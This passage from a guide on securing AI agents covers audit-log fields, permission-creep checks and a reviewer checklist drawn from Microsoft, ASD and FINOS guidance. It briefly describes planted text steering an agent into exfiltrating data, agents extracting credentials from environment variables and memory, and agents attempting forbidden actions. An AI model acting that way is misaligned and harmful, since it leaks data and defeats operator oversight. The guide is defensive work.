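| Authority | Support role; refunds under $500; version 14 of the refund rule |
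| Action | Refund $40 |
| Target | Order 5512, to the original card |
| Evidence | The customer's message and photo; an order record showing $40 paid and no earlier refund |
| Result | Allowed by the gate; confirmed by the payment company at 10:42 |

The evidence field is the easiest to leave out and often the most useful. Anthropic warns that when planted text steers an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. An investigator needs to know what the model read before the call. The entry can point to a protected copy of that text instead of repeating it, so that it doesn't spread secrets the way Azure SRE Agent did. Microsoft also wants a record of what data each action carried.

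The gate and the tools should write the log and store it where the agent can't change it. The agent's own explanation is worth keeping, but only as its account, not as a record of what happened. The log should also include refused calls. A sudden rise in refusals after a model update may mean that the new model is attempting forbidden actions the old one didn't, or that a rule now blocks legitimate work. When the agent runs inside a virtual machine, the company's usual monitoring may not capture these events, so the operator has to export them.

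To notice when permissions grow, an operator can save a list of a role's tools, argument limits, approved sites and credential permissions on the day someone approves the role. A weekly job then builds the same list from the live system, not from the settings file, and sends any additions to the role's owner. Comparing the list with the logs also shows which permissions have gone unused for, say, 90 days. Those are candidates for removal, though some may still be necessary for rare tasks.

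Access can also grow without any change to the list of permissions. If a role may read the support folder and someone starts storing payroll files there, the agent can read those too. The operator has to check what each permission now gives access to, as well as whether it is still on the list.

### A checklist for a reviewer

Microsoft reviews its agent platform with five questions, which cover tampering with the controls, alternative routes, data paths, traceability and missing evidence. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies starts with limiting privileges. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, includes *Unified sandboxed agent runtime* in its catalogue of controls. The entry links the runtime to threats such as growing permissions, harmful chains of permitted calls, corrupted memory and credential theft.

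All three treat an agent's access as a risk in itself and recognise that actions that look authorised can still do harm, but they differ on design. FINOS describes a sandbox that contains all the agent's reasoning and execution and handles its credentials securely inside. Microsoft moved the reasoning outside the sandbox and keeps real credentials out too. Microsoft's design is safer when the agent runs its own code because, as FINOS notes, an agent might extract credentials from places such as environment variables and process memory. The difference matters less for an agent with a few fixed tools and no shell.

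Neither Microsoft's questions nor the FINOS entry covers how quickly staff can stop a run, whether they can reverse its actions, or how much legitimate work the limits block. The last three rows of the checklist cover these points and the repeated tests. "Yes" is the safe answer in every row.

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Are the agent's permissions, credentials and policy software beyond its reach? | A failed attempt to change or read them from inside the runtime |
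| Does a forbidden effect stay blocked by every route, including a chain of permitted calls? | Results from a script and from a model told to look for other routes |
| Is the role's access still no broader than its tasks need? | A dated comparison of approved and live permissions |
| Does the operator know every path by which private data can enter or leave? | A list of paths, with a boundary test for each exit |
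| Does one user's saved text stay out of other users' runs until someone approves it? | A harmless marker that doesn't appear in the next user's run |
| Can an investigator trace any important action? | One real action traced through all six log fields |
| Does the agent stop or ask when evidence is missing, old or unclear? | A test with a data source switched off |
| Does someone test the limits after every change, and isolation before every run? | Dated results, including failures |
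| Can staff stop a run and revoke its access within a stated time? | A timed rehearsal |
| Can staff reverse mistakes, and do the limits leave the agent able to do its job? | A practice restoration, and a count of legitimate calls refused |
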